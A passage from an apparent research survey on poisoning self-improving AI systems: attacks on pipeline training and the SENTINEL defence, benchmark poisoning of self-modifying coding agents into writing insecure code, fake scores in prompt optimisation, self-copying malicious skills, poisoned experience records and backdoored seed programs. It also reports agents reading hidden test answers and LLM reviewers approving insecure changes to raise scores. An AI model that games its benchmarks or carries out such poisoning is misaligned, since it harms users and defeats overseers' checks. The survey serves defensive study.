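| Gradients replaced by constants, random or old values, or with heavy noise | 94–100% | 3.94–10.81 | 3.82–3.83 |
| Gradients replaced by subtle noise | 86–88% | 4.17–4.22 | 3.94–3.97 |
| Gradients with some or all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89–3.99 | 3.89–3.99 |

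SENTINEL missed reversed gradients entirely. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks it misses do limited damage, and the damage is small compared with a loss of 11.76. Still, a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model's perplexity is nearly a fifth higher.

Detection was also less reliable on larger models. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL missed one kind of false activation completely, and when peers sent old activations, most of the peers it banned were honest. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it caught 69% of the malicious peers. Having a second peer repeat every calculation would catch them all but would halve the training speed.

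All of these tests had several attackers, but they colluded by acting at the same time rather than by dividing a task. With three malicious and five honest peers per stage, detection kept working when no more than 60% of the attackers acted together. Above 60%, SENTINEL increasingly flagged honest peers, probably because the attackers pulled the moving average towards themselves. In a separate test, SENTINEL caught all the attackers who knew the method and tried to drift slowly away from the moving average.

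The scheme also needs trusted verifiers, an initial period with only honest peers and an honest majority at every stage. The researchers assigned exactly the same share of attackers to each stage, but if 32 of 128 peers are malicious and the assignment is random, the chance that attackers make up at least half of some stage is over 80%. Colluders who can choose their stage need only four of the 128 peers to make up half of one.

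An attacker's position affects how much damage it can do, as in a network of neighbours. False activations affect every later stage, and then the whole model through the gradients. False gradients affect only the earlier stages. SENTINEL assumes that honest peers hold the first and last stages.

Dolatabadi and colleagues name backdoors as a threat outside their scheme's scope, and nobody appears to have tested SENTINEL against the one-stage backdoor. SENTINEL would probably miss it, because the backdoor hardly affects ordinary text and the attacker adds it gradually enough for the moving average to adapt. Colluders at several stages could also spread the change over more layers, so that each stage would have to change less.

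## Poisoned benchmarks and feedback in self-modifying coding agents

In federated training, an attacker has to change the parameters of a shared model. A self-modifying coding agent usually rewrites the tools and instructions around its language model, guided by its results on a benchmark, and leaves the model itself unchanged. An attacker who supplies the benchmark can therefore influence what the agent writes without directly modifying the agent or the model.

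In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno wrote a benchmark that only insecure code could pass and used it to test three published systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. SICA and Hyperagents then produced insecure code on every ordinary task in the main test. The Darwin Gödel Machine did so only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, and only with one of three language models.

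### From test results to changes in the agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents from its archive by weighted chance. An agent that still fails some tasks gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. With no children, an agent that solves 40% of the tasks has a weight of 0.27, and one that solves 60% has a weight of 0.73. A better score brings many more descendants, however the agent achieved it.

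A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes the improvement. On SWE-bench, this model is also given the hidden tests and their results, so whoever writes the benchmark also writes part of the model's input. The improvements are often new tools, such as an editor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments that could replace a few lines instead of overwriting the whole file.

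Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe SICA, which always builds on its best version so far. It ranks versions by

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ is the cost per problem in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. An agent that goes from failing every task to passing them all gains 0.5, and a security flaw in its answers costs it nothing. Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to 53%.

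SICA can also write tools, including one that finds where a name is defined in Python code. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that it exploited the fact that their test material was mostly Python. In the poisoning experiments, however, SICA changed the standing instructions it gives itself before each task. A committee of three language-model reviewers examines every change before SICA adopts it.

Hyperagents combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which edits the task agent and itself. The meta agent can read the code and all earlier results, but in the main experiments it could not change how the system scored agents or chose parents. In the poisoning experiments, the meta agent changed the task agent's instructions.

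All three systems are meant to make improvements on a benchmark that carry over to other tasks, and to some extent they do. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. In *Hyperagents*, meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and training robots were also good at producing agents that grade mathematics. Harmful behavior learned on a benchmark could carry over in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warned that changes made only to raise a benchmark score might introduce security flaws.

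### A benchmark that only insecure code can pass

When a program fetches a web page over HTTPS, it normally checks the site's certificate to confirm it has reached the right site. A program that skips this check still works, but anyone who can intercept the connection can read or alter the traffic. Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable, for instance when connecting to a company's internal server that issued its own certificate.

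Roesner and Kohno's benchmark has five short Python exercises that ask for a function to fetch a web page. In the poisoned version, every test server uses a self-signed certificate, so code that verifies certificates fails. The clean version differs only in that its servers have trusted certificates. The task descriptions don't mention certificates, and the tests check only whether the page arrives. An attacker who controls the benchmark could also directly reward code that skips verification, but that would be easier to notice.

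The experiments model a single attacker, so they involve no coordination. The agents evolved for 12 generations in the Darwin Gödel Machine, four in SICA and five in Hyperagents. Each evolved agent then did ten ordinary fetching tasks, three times each. The sites had valid certificates, and the tasks gave no reason to skip checking them.

| System | Language model | Insecure answers after the poisoned benchmark | Insecure answers after the clean benchmark |
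|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not tested |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not tested |
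| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |

The 30 answers in each run come from a single evolved agent, so they aren't 30 independent results. Counting by run is fairer, and the attack worked in seven of 11 poisoned runs, including all five on SICA and Hyperagents. The researchers tested the best-scoring agent that carried the new tool or instruction, even if a user would have run a different one. In the seven successful runs, a user would have run that same agent.

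SICA adopted the harmful instruction within two generations and Hyperagents within three. Some of these instructions were conditional. One of SICA's covered servers with self-signed certificates, but the agent also skipped the certificate check for ordinary public sites. With Sonnet, SICA wrote an instruction to provide a way to turn the check off "when needed", but then turned it off every time.

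SICA's reviewers did not prevent this. In the runs with Qwen, all three approved of skipping the check everywhere because it raised the score. Their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet, the agent pointed out that its guidance was bad security practice and proposed a safer version, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the harmful instruction stayed. In a later experiment, the researchers added a security reviewer, which also approved the change at first.

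### Why the Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to poison

The original Darwin Gödel Machine prompts its diagnosing model to propose general improvements to coding ability and to avoid fixes for particular tasks. In early trials with the poisoned benchmark, the model proposed improvements such as better testing and file editing, and never a tool that produced insecure code. The designers wrote the prompt to stop agents from specialising in the benchmark, not for security, but a poisoned benchmark works by making agents specialise in it.

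To find out what was blocking the attack, Roesner and Kohno removed this advice and added encouragement to write tools for recurring kinds of problem, including tools that insert ready-made code into an answer. A real attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not make these changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine results in the table therefore show the risk in a less cautious design, not a successful attack on the published system.

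Even with the changed prompt, the poison took effect only if the agent wrote a tool that produced insecure code, the tool survived selection, and later agents used it. All of this happened with Qwen, and the evolved agents called their insecure tool in 59 of 60 answers. With gpt-oss, one of the two runs produced a tool that skipped the check by default, but the agent never used it and wrote secure code without it. With Sonnet, one run produced a tool that searched for the right certificates, and the other produced a tool that made the check by default. The Sonnet agents passed only 20% and 40% of the poisoned tasks, so an operator who looked only at the score would have preferred contaminated agents.

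Sonnet produced safe code in the Darwin Gödel Machine and insecure code in SICA and Hyperagents, which suggests that the design of the surrounding system matters a great deal. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the three systems differ in many ways besides their prompts. Some models also could not be run in every system, because gpt-oss was too weak to improve SICA and none of the open models tested could produce working improvements in Hyperagents.

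### Beyond simple fetching tasks

The ten ordinary tasks closely resembled the benchmark because they all asked for a function that fetches a page, so the researchers added five tasks in which fetching was only a small part of the job, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. The original agents never skipped the certificate check. The contaminated agents skipped it in 101 of 105 answers when the description mentioned HTTPS, and in 92 of 105 when the only hint was a web address.

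The contaminated code also did what the tasks asked, so a user who tested only whether it worked would find nothing wrong. Asking for security did not reliably help. One contaminated Hyperagents agent skipped the check even in a function whose name contained the word "secure".

### Flaws that spread and flaws that did not

Roesner and Kohno initially tried five flaws, including skipping the certificate check. Because a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes around a thousand calls to a language model, they first tested each flaw in stages. They asked the diagnosing model, with its changed prompt, for 40 proposals per flaw. If enough proposals contained the flaw, they ran the model again until it had produced 24 new ones that did. They then had the agent build the tools proposed in those 24 and counted how many of the finished tools still contained the flaw.

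| Flaw | Proposals with the flaw, out of 40 (gpt-oss, Qwen) | Finished tools with the flaw, out of 24 (gpt-oss, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a check on who may read a record | 0, 0 | Not tested |
| Running untrusted text as code | 1, 2 | Not tested |
| Following redirects to unapproved sites | 0, 2 | Not tested |
| Skipping the certificate check | 11, 10 | 19, 22 |
| A hidden command that returns every record | 7, 9 | 5, 6 |

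The diagnosing model often proposed a safe version. For instance, after seeing answers that ran untrusted text as code, it suggested a tool that would evaluate formulas safely. In two other cases, poisoning could add little because the model already wrote the flaw on most clean tasks.

The hidden command passed these first tests but mostly failed in full runs. When the benchmark's reference solutions contained the command but the tests did not require it, no evolved agent used it on ordinary tasks in any of four runs. When the tests did require it, one of two runs with Qwen in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that added it to 12 of 30 answers. Most of that agent's other answers were too broken to run. A run with gpt-oss failed, as did single runs of SICA and Hyperagents. The agents in SICA and Hyperagents correctly worked out why they were failing, but they responded by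 getting better at finding hidden requirements, not by adding the command routinely.

From these results, the researchers listed conditions that together were enough for an attack. The tasks must be impossible to pass without the flaw, and their error messages must let the agent discover this. The task descriptions should contain few clues about when the flaw is appropriate, so that the agent adopts it everywhere. The flaw must cause no visible failure on ordinary tasks, or selection would remove it. It should also be familiar code. Language models are trained on many programs that skip certificate checks, whereas the hidden command was unique to the benchmark.

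The attack also requires a language model that writes secure code by default. If the model already writes the flaw, it passes the poisoned tasks immediately, and no failure leads the agent to modify itself. The attack worked better when the system's prompts did not discourage specialised changes or mention security.

Calling these conditions "enough" slightly overstates the case, because Sonnet in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine seems to meet all of them and the attack still failed in both runs. The list is better read as a guide to which attacks are worth trying, and it worked well as one. The researchers gave it to a coding model, which suggested new flaws and wrote benchmarks for them under their direction. Two of these benchmarks partly succeeded on all three systems, in one run each.

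The first benchmark involved signed tokens, which a server uses to confirm that data is genuine. It supplied the wrong keys, so only code that ignored the signature could read the data. On ordinary tasks with correct keys, the evolved agents ignored the signature in 43 of 48 answers in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 of 48 in Hyperagents and 15 of 48 in SICA. The other benchmark encouraged unsafe loading of configuration files, which can let a malicious file run commands. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine used the most dangerous loading method in all 30 answers. Hyperagents used a less dangerous one in 23 of 30 answers, and SICA did so in 9 of 30. The original agents made neither mistake.

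### Thompson's compiler

Roesner and Kohno compare their attack with one from Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. When Thompson's doctored compiler compiled the login program, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added the code that made both of these changes. Programmers could inspect the compiler's source code, find nothing wrong, recompile it and still end up with a doctored compiler. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

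Each version of a self-modifying agent produces the next one, so a flaw in one version can reach all its descendants. After further evolution on the clean benchmark, the contaminated agents still gave at least 28 insecure answers out of 30. Inherited flaws already matter outside research because coding agents now write much of the code for their own later versions, although people review it.

Unlike Thompson's compiler, which actively restored the flaw, the agents kept it because nothing in the clean benchmark gave them a reason to remove it. The experiments do not show that an agent would restore the instruction if somebody deleted it. The agents' flaw is also easier to find, because their tools and instructions are ordinary text that anyone with access to the agent can read, whereas Thompson's changes existed only in the compiled program.

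Thompson's attacker had to tamper with the compiler, but someone who poisons a benchmark doesn't need access to the agent and may not know who will use the benchmark. Poisoning a benchmark is less reliable than Thompson's attack, which worked every time, because its success depends on a system and a language model that the attacker does not choose.

### False scores in prompt optimisation

A simpler kind of self-improvement changes only the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before each request. The model answers a batch of queries, a program scores the answers, and another program, the optimiser, which is also a language model, uses the results to rewrite the prompt. An attacker can poison the queries or the scores.

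Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, compared the two. They modelled a single attacker and mostly used GPT-4.1 to answer queries and rewrite the prompt. The optimiser worked through 50 batches of ten queries. After each rewrite, the researchers measured how many of 300 other harmful requests the model answered. This rate started at 7% to 8% with GPT-4.1 and 1% with GPT-5.1. The table shows the highest rate in each run and the reported rise from the starting rate.

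| What the optimiser received | Highest rate | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries with true helpfulness scores | 5% | −2 |
| Harmful queries with true correctness scores | 27% | 18 |
| Harmful queries with harmfulness scores labelled as helpfulness | 54% | 48 |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 | 24% | 24 |
| Harmful queries with false scores in their text, plus true helpfulness scores | 30% | 23 |
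| The same, with true correctness scores | 56% | 48 |
| False scores in the text, with a tenth of the queries harmful | 18% | 10 |
| False scores in the text, with the highlighting defence | 15% | 7 |

Harmful queries alone backfired because the optimiser instructed the model to refuse such requests, which the helpfulness scores apparently rewarded. Scores for correctness alone did not reward refusals, so the operator's choice of scoring program could weaken the model's safety even when every score was accurate.

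False scores were the greatest danger. An attacker who controlled the scoring service could return a harmfulness score labelled as helpfulness, and the optimiser would rewrite the prompt to increase it. Such an attack is hard to notice because no one can tell from a number alone what it measures.

An attacker can mislead the optimiser without access to the scoring service. In what Zhao and colleagues call a fake reward attack, the attacker adds text that looks like a score to each query, with high scores for requests likely to produce a harmful answer and low scores for the rest. Because the optimiser receives queries and scores together, it can treat the added text as real feedback. Any customer whose queries end up in the optimiser's data could attempt this.

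The highlighting defence puts markers around each query so that the optimiser can separate the user's text from the real score. It reduced the rise from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness scores. It cannot help when the scores themselves are false, and an attacker who knew the markers could try to imitate them.

Each figure is for the worst of 50 prompts in a single run, so chance could have raised some of the figures. Chance probably accounts for only a small part of the larger rises, since the worst prompt in the run with true helpfulness scores was slightly safer than the initial prompt.

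### Poisoning and gaming

A self-improving agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by finding a way to score well that its designers did not intend. Roesner and Kohno saw this while preparing their experiments. Hyperagents hid the tests and reference solutions from the agent but left them in the version history of the task files, where Sonnet 4.5 found them in some early runs. The researchers removed this history from Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine before the main experiments, and the developers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem.

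This is gaming, because the agent got points without doing the work, through a flaw in an evaluator built in good faith. With the poisoned benchmark, the agent wrote code that could fetch pages from the test servers, and the evaluator scored that code as the evaluator's author intended. The harm came later, when the agent treated a solution to unusual tasks as a rule for all tasks.

Gaming and poisoning need different remedies. Hiding the answers better or adding secret tests makes gaming harder, but secret tests written by the same malicious author would reward the same insecure code. On new tasks, an agent that has learned to look up answers will probably do worse if there are none to find, while a poisoned agent can do as well as before and still write insecure code.

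Benchmark poisoning and benchmark gaming can reinforce each other, since an agent that looks up the answers to a poisoned benchmark will find insecure ones to copy. In both cases, the agent changes itself to suit a score that is an imperfect measure of what people want. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that keeping its final test tasks away from the agents does not stop them from gaming the tasks they train on.

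### A few poisoned tasks among many

Roesner and Kohno made every task in the poisoned benchmarks require the flaw, so that the agents' logs would fill with failures that pointed to the same change. They left open whether poisoning a small share of the tasks in a large benchmark would work. That case is the closest to a coordinated attack, because several contributors to a public benchmark could each submit one or two tasks built around the same flaw. A single task involving an internal server would look reasonable to a reviewer.

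A rough estimate suggests that selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine would do little to spread the flaw if only a few tasks were poisoned, because the clean tasks would dilute their effect. If five of 500 tasks are poisoned, passing them raises an agent's score by one percentage point. For an agent that solves 40% of the tasks, this increases its chance of becoming a parent by only about 7%.

The diagnosing model, however, looks at failures, and a secure agent fails the poisoned tasks every time. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks has 300 failures, five of them poisoned. If the system picked one failure at random in each of 80 cycles, it would have a 74% chance of picking a poisoned one at least once. As the agent improved, the poisoned tasks would make up a larger share of its failures, reaching five of 50 at a 90% success rate.

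After a poisoned task was picked, the diagnosing model would still have to propose an insecure tool. In the early tests on the certificate check, it did so in 21 of 80 proposals. At that rate, the chance of at least one insecure proposal in 80 cycles would be about 30%. The true figure is probably lower, because those tests used the changed prompt and logs full of similar failures. Once an insecure tool got in, there would be little selection against it, because it would not lower the agent's score on the other 495 tasks.

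Of the work covered here, only the prompt-optimisation experiments measured dilution, and they tested a different kind of system. False scores raised the rate of harmful answers by 23 points when all the queries were harmful, and still raised it by 10 points when only a tenth were, or about one per batch.

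## Poisoned skills, seed programs and experience in shared libraries

Besides poisoning a benchmark, which changes an agent through the tasks the agent fails, an attacker can poison the material that agents store and reuse: skills, records of earlier tasks, and the seed programs from which an evolutionary search starts. This material often comes from many people, and later versions build on it, so one bad entry can affect many versions after it.

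Experiments have demonstrated such attacks on skills and task records. In one experiment, agents copied malicious code from skills they had read into new skills they wrote. With three of the six language models, the infection continued after the researchers removed the original skills. In another experiment, three false records among 30 were enough to change a shared skill in most trials. Attacks through seed programs are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

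### Skills that agents copy

An ordinary malicious skill does its harm when an agent runs it, so deleting the skill ends the attack. *EVOMAL*, published in August 2026, describes self-poisoning, an attack that can continue after the original skill is deleted. The agent reads a malicious skill as an example and copies the harmful part into a new skill that it writes for its current task. It then runs the new skill and stores it in the library, where agents can copy it again in later tasks. Because the agent chooses the new skill's name, a blocklist of the attacker's skill names won't catch it.

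The experiments modelled one attacker, who placed eight malicious skills in a library with 232 harmless ones. Each malicious skill wrapped a useful helper, such as a tool for running tests, in standard-looking code that was labelled mandatory and stole secret keys. For each task, a search showed the agent the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task, and the agent then wrote a new tool. It could read the stored skills but not call them, so any harm had to come from copying their code. The keys were fake, and the code could send them only to a test server on the same machine.

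The agent self-poisoning rate is the share of tasks in which the agent writes and stores a new skill that reproduces the planted pattern. It is the product of two rates:

$$\text{self-poisoning rate} = \Pr(\text{search shows a planted skill}) \times \Pr(\text{agent copies it} \mid \text{shown})$$

Of 153 SWE-bench tasks, the search returned at least one planted skill for 78.4%, whichever model the agent used. The six models copied from a planted skill in 25.9% to 53.3% of those cases, so the self-poisoning rate across all tasks was 20.3% to 41.8%. Depending on the model, the agent wrote 31 to 64 new malicious skills, leaving its library with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted. Almost all the copies worked when the agent ran them. The models ranged from 22 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied most often.

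The agents seem to have imitated the planted code more than they followed its instructions. DeepSeek copied the harmful part on 11.1% of tasks even without the surrounding code that claimed to be mandatory. Adding stronger demands to the skills' descriptions did not help the attacker, and in one test it lowered the rate by 9.4 percentage points.

The attack also depended on how well the planted helpers fitted the task. DeepSeek's rate was 84% on tasks from pytest, a testing tool, and 0% on tasks from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The researchers picked the 153 tasks because they involved software tools like the planted ones. Across all 500 tasks in that version of SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%.

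Tailoring the planted skills' names and descriptions to one kind of task raised the rate to as much as 86.7%, for Qwen3-Coder-Next on 15 pytest tasks. But the same test registered copying on 46.7% of those tasks when the skills contained neither the mandatory-looking code nor anything harmful. Part of the 86.7% may therefore come from ordinary resemblance between tools for the same job.

Planting more skills helped only up to a point. With DeepSeek, the rate was 19.6% with one planted skill, 21.6% with two, 41.8% with eight and 43.1% with sixteen. Once the search regularly shows a planted skill, adding more does not make the agent more likely to copy it. The researchers varied the number of skills, not the number of attackers. But because the search compares only descriptions and tasks, eight people who publish one skill each should do about as well as one person who publishes eight. Shrinking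 the library helped the attacker more. With eight planted skills and only 64 harmless ones, the rate was 60.1%.

### After the planted skills are gone

To test persistence, the researchers let the library evolve for five rounds. After each round, they replaced half of the unplanted skills with ones the agent had just written. In one version, they also removed the eight planted skills after the initial round.

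Three of the six models stayed infected after the removal. Qwen3's self-poisoning rate rose to 68%, Gemma 4's rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's held steady. The rates for DeepSeek and MiniMax fell back to the baseline immediately, and GPT-OSS's fell slowly.

*EVOMAL* explains the difference with a formula like those for epidemics. The average number of new infected skills that each infected skill produces per round is

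$$\rho = c\,q\,\phi$$

where $c$ is the chance that the agent copies the skill when it sees it, $q$ is the number of tasks per round for which the search shows it, and $\phi$ is the share of new skills that enter the next library. Suppose an infected skill comes up in five tasks, the agent copies it 40% of the time, and the library keeps three quarters of new skills. Then $\rho$ is 1.5, and eight infected skills become 12 in the next round and 18 in the one after. If the skill comes up in only two tasks, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the infection dies out.

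This is why the model that copied most did not have the most persistent infection. Qwen3 and Gemma wrote general helpers, and the search still returned infected ones in about 65% of later tasks. DeepSeek wrote tools for particular problems, and its infected skills stopped coming up after the removal. The formula does not fully explain this, because DeepSeek's skills each matched about 12 tasks when tested one at a time, which predicts rapid growth. The researchers think the copies competed for the same few tasks and crowded one another out of the search results.

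The set-up favoured copying, because the agent had to write a new tool for every task and half the library changed in each round. When only a quarter changed, DeepSeek's infection did not grow, even though the planted skills stayed in place. An agent that mostly reuses existing skills would copy less often, although it might run a planted skill directly. The rates also apply to an agent with no protection, and a short warning in its instructions prevented nearly all the copying.

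### How many users' records become one skill

People can also influence a shared skill without publishing one. SkillClaw, a system for agents with many users, collects logs of users' sessions and groups them by skill. A language model called the evolver compares each group with the current skill and decides whether to refine it, create a new one or change nothing. All users then receive any changes.

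In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can read the current skill and submit session records but can't see other users' records or the evolver's instructions. Each false record adds a step to a real spreadsheet task and makes that step look like the reason the task succeeded. As a harmless analogy, if three logs showed a spreadsheet opening only after the user renamed it "final", an evolver would probably add advice to rename files.

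The researchers tried to plant four behaviours: sending data to an outside address, deleting source files, switching to a different source of software packages, and turning off safety checks. When three of the 30 records were false, the new skill contained the intended behaviour in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The trials used six language models as evolvers, and the attack's success rate ranged from 70% with GPT-5.4 to 100% with two others.

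Chen and colleagues then varied the number of false records and the size of the batch.

| False records | Records in the batch | False share | Trials in which the skill took up the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 20% of trials with one false record in a batch of 30 and in 88% with three in a batch of 100, although the share of false records was almost the same. The number of matching records mattered far more than their share of the batch, much as the number of poisoned documents did in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. This is probably because the evolver looks for recurring patterns, so it can dismiss one odd log as an accident but treats two or three that agree as experience worth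 keeping. The samples are small, and the tests with larger and smaller batches used a single strong model, so the exact thresholds may differ in other settings.

These tests come close to modelling a coalition, but they varied the number of records, not the number of people. SkillClaw's core procedure does not check whether records come from independent users, so three colluders with one record each should do as well as one person with three. If the system required support from several users, a group would have an advantage, because its members could provide that support while a lone attacker would need fake accounts.

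Each batch in these trials contained a fixed number of false records, but in a live system the number would vary. If attackers supplied 3% of all records and the system drew 30 at random for each update, a batch would contain two or more of theirs about 23% of the time. Over ten updates, the chance of at least one such batch would be about 92%. If the attackers supplied 10% of the records, 82% of batches would contain two or more of theirs.

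When the researchers split the behaviour into fragments across the records, it entered the skill in only 11 of 25 trials, compared with all 25 when the records tied the behaviour to the task's success. The fragments also had no clear link to success, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from splitting. The result still suggests that attackers do better when they all repeat the same account than when each supplies part of it.

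The attack was less successful on Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each record separately before merging the lessons. Again with three false records in 30, the behaviour entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Success varied widely with the kind of behaviour. Turning off safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw, at 97.3%, and the hardest in Trace2Skill, at 18.7%. In the false records for Trace2Skill, the attacker described failed tasks and blamed each failure on a missing step. A missing safety check is a plausible reason for failure, but to get the checks turned off, the attacker had to claim that a task failed because they were still on.

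All these figures count changes to the text of a skill. The researchers did not run the planted steps, and they switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. They also stopped after one update. In a system that keeps updating, agents that follow a poisoned skill would produce new records of the same behaviour, and the evolver could wrongly count these as independent confirmation.

### Disguised actions and genuine successes

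A record that openly describes a harmful step may alert the system that reads it. Two other attacks avoid this. SkillJack hides a harmful action behind an innocent description, while SkillPoison uses only records of work that succeeded.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 records that presented, for example, sending data to an outsider as a routine backup. Two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, turned these records into skills. A language model acting as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of the original records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. For Anything2Skill, the figures were 100% and 44.4%.

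Labelling explains part of the drop. In a separate sample of SkillX's skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only their contents and 10.0% when also given their harmless-sounding names and descriptions. But the comparison with the original records may exaggerate the effect, because SkillX wrote roughly four skills per record and some may have contained only the harmless steps.

Deleting the poisoned records did not remove the skills. In a test with 25 tasks, the system selected a rule-breaking skill in ten tasks before the deletion and in eight afterwards, which is the basis for the claim that 80% of successful attacks persist. The sample is too small for the precise figure to mean much, but the result makes sense because the skills are stored separately from the records.

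SkillJack's other success rates are weak evidence of how the attack would perform in realistic libraries. On SkillX, where 305 of the library's 356 skills were poisoned, the system chose a harmful skill for 56.2% of the attack tasks. The rate was 89.2% on Anything2Skill, where every skill in the library was poisoned. An attack counted as successful if the system selected a skill that detectors judged harmful; no agent had to carry out the action. All the experiments used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and none involved coordinated attackers.

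The attack in *SKILLPOISON* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) relies on a rule that is right in some situations and wrong in others. Suppose an agent judges that two sentences mean the same thing if they contain the same words. This works for many pairs but fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The researchers chose records of tasks where such a rule gave the right answer and attached notes crediting the rule for the success. They took the records from several categories of task so that the system would treat the rule as generally valid. Checking whether the work was correct would reveal nothing wrong with any record.

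With 15 records, the attack succeeded in at most 95.71% of test cases, when Trace2Skill formed a skill for recognising paraphrases. With another system, AutoSkill, it succeeded in 17.86% on the same task. On a benchmark of data-analysis code, the rates were 30.56% with AutoSkill and 36.64% with Trace2Skill. The attack again succeeded less often with fewer records. With Trace2Skill, the success rate on paraphrases was 23.5% with five records and 73.5% with ten, while on code it was about 14% with either number.

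| Attack | What the records contain | What counts as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' attack | A harmful step that seems to explain the result | The new skill contains the behaviour | 91.0% on SkillClaw, 61.5% on Trace2Skill |
| SkillJack | A harmful action described as routine work | The system selects a skill that detectors judge harmful | 56.2% on SkillX, 89.2% on Anything2Skill |
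| SkillPoison | Correct work, credited to a rule that sometimes fails | The agent makes the intended mistake | 17.86% to 95.71%, depending on the task and system |

SkillPoison is probably the hardest of these attacks to detect from the records alone, but it only makes agents give wrong answers, whereas SkillJack aims at actions such as stealing data. SkillPoison's attacker must also be able to choose which records the system learns from and attach notes to them. In the experiments, the attacker appears to have chosen all 15 records behind each skill, so the results do not show how well the attack would work if honest users' records were mixed in.

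Zhang and colleagues also ran a pilot test of two attacks, SkillJack and the one by Chen and colleagues, on Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. In 36 trials, the systems rejected the behaviour 24 times, kept part of it nine times and fully adopted it three times, all under SkillJack. Chen and colleagues' attack failed in all nine trials on Trace2Skill, although they had reported a 61.5% success rate on that system.

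The main SkillPoison experiments add to the puzzle, because Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded there in 93.55% of the paraphrase cases on Trace2Skill, almost as often as SkillPoison itself. One possible explanation is that the systems accept a faulty rule of thumb much more readily than an openly harmful action. In any case, an attack's success rate for one behaviour on one system does not reliably predict its success rate for other behaviours or systems.

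### Bad ancestors in a program archive

A poisoned seed program could spread through an evolutionary search because later programs inherit its code. Suppose a contributor submits a good circle-packing program with a hidden line that does something else. The evaluator checks the circles and gives the program a high score, so the system often picks it as a parent. Each child keeps the line unless the language model happens to remove it. If each edit had a 5% chance of removing the line, about 36% of lineages would still carry it after 20 generations.

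The line could also spread to programs with no infected parent if the language model copied it from a program shown as inspiration, and to other islands when the islands exchanged programs. Selection would not remove the line as long as it did not lower the score.

TurboEvolve, which starts its searches from pools of seed programs, makes this easier. It sorts the seeds into groups of similar programs, one for each island, and puts the best 30% of each group into a shared pool. Before the search begins, each island replaces some of its weaker seeds with a random selection from the other islands' entries in that pool. With five islands of 20 seeds each, a program among the best six in its group would have a 25% chance of being copied to any given other island and a 68% chance of being copied to at least one.

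Several contributors could get a similar head start by submitting programs that look different but share the hidden part. Near-identical programs would probably land in the same group and start on one island, whereas different-looking ones could start on several. The attackers would then have more lines of descent, so losing the hidden part in one would matter less.

In their work on TurboEvolve, Yang and colleagues caution that seed programs from untrusted sources may contain backdoors that evolution spreads or refines. They tested no attack, and their own seeds came from earlier runs of their system. Spreading seems the likelier danger, because a search improves what its evaluator scores and so cannot refine a hidden part that doesn't affect the score.

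The closest experimental support comes from other kinds of systems. *EVOMAL* shows that a language model copies harmful code from examples it reads, and Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents kept their insecure habits through further evolution on a clean benchmark. Neither result shows how long a hidden line would survive in a program archive, where the language model rewrites the same code many times and often tries to simplify it. An experiment could measure this safely by planting a harmless marker in one seed program and counting the descendants that still carry it.

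### Campaigns in public marketplaces

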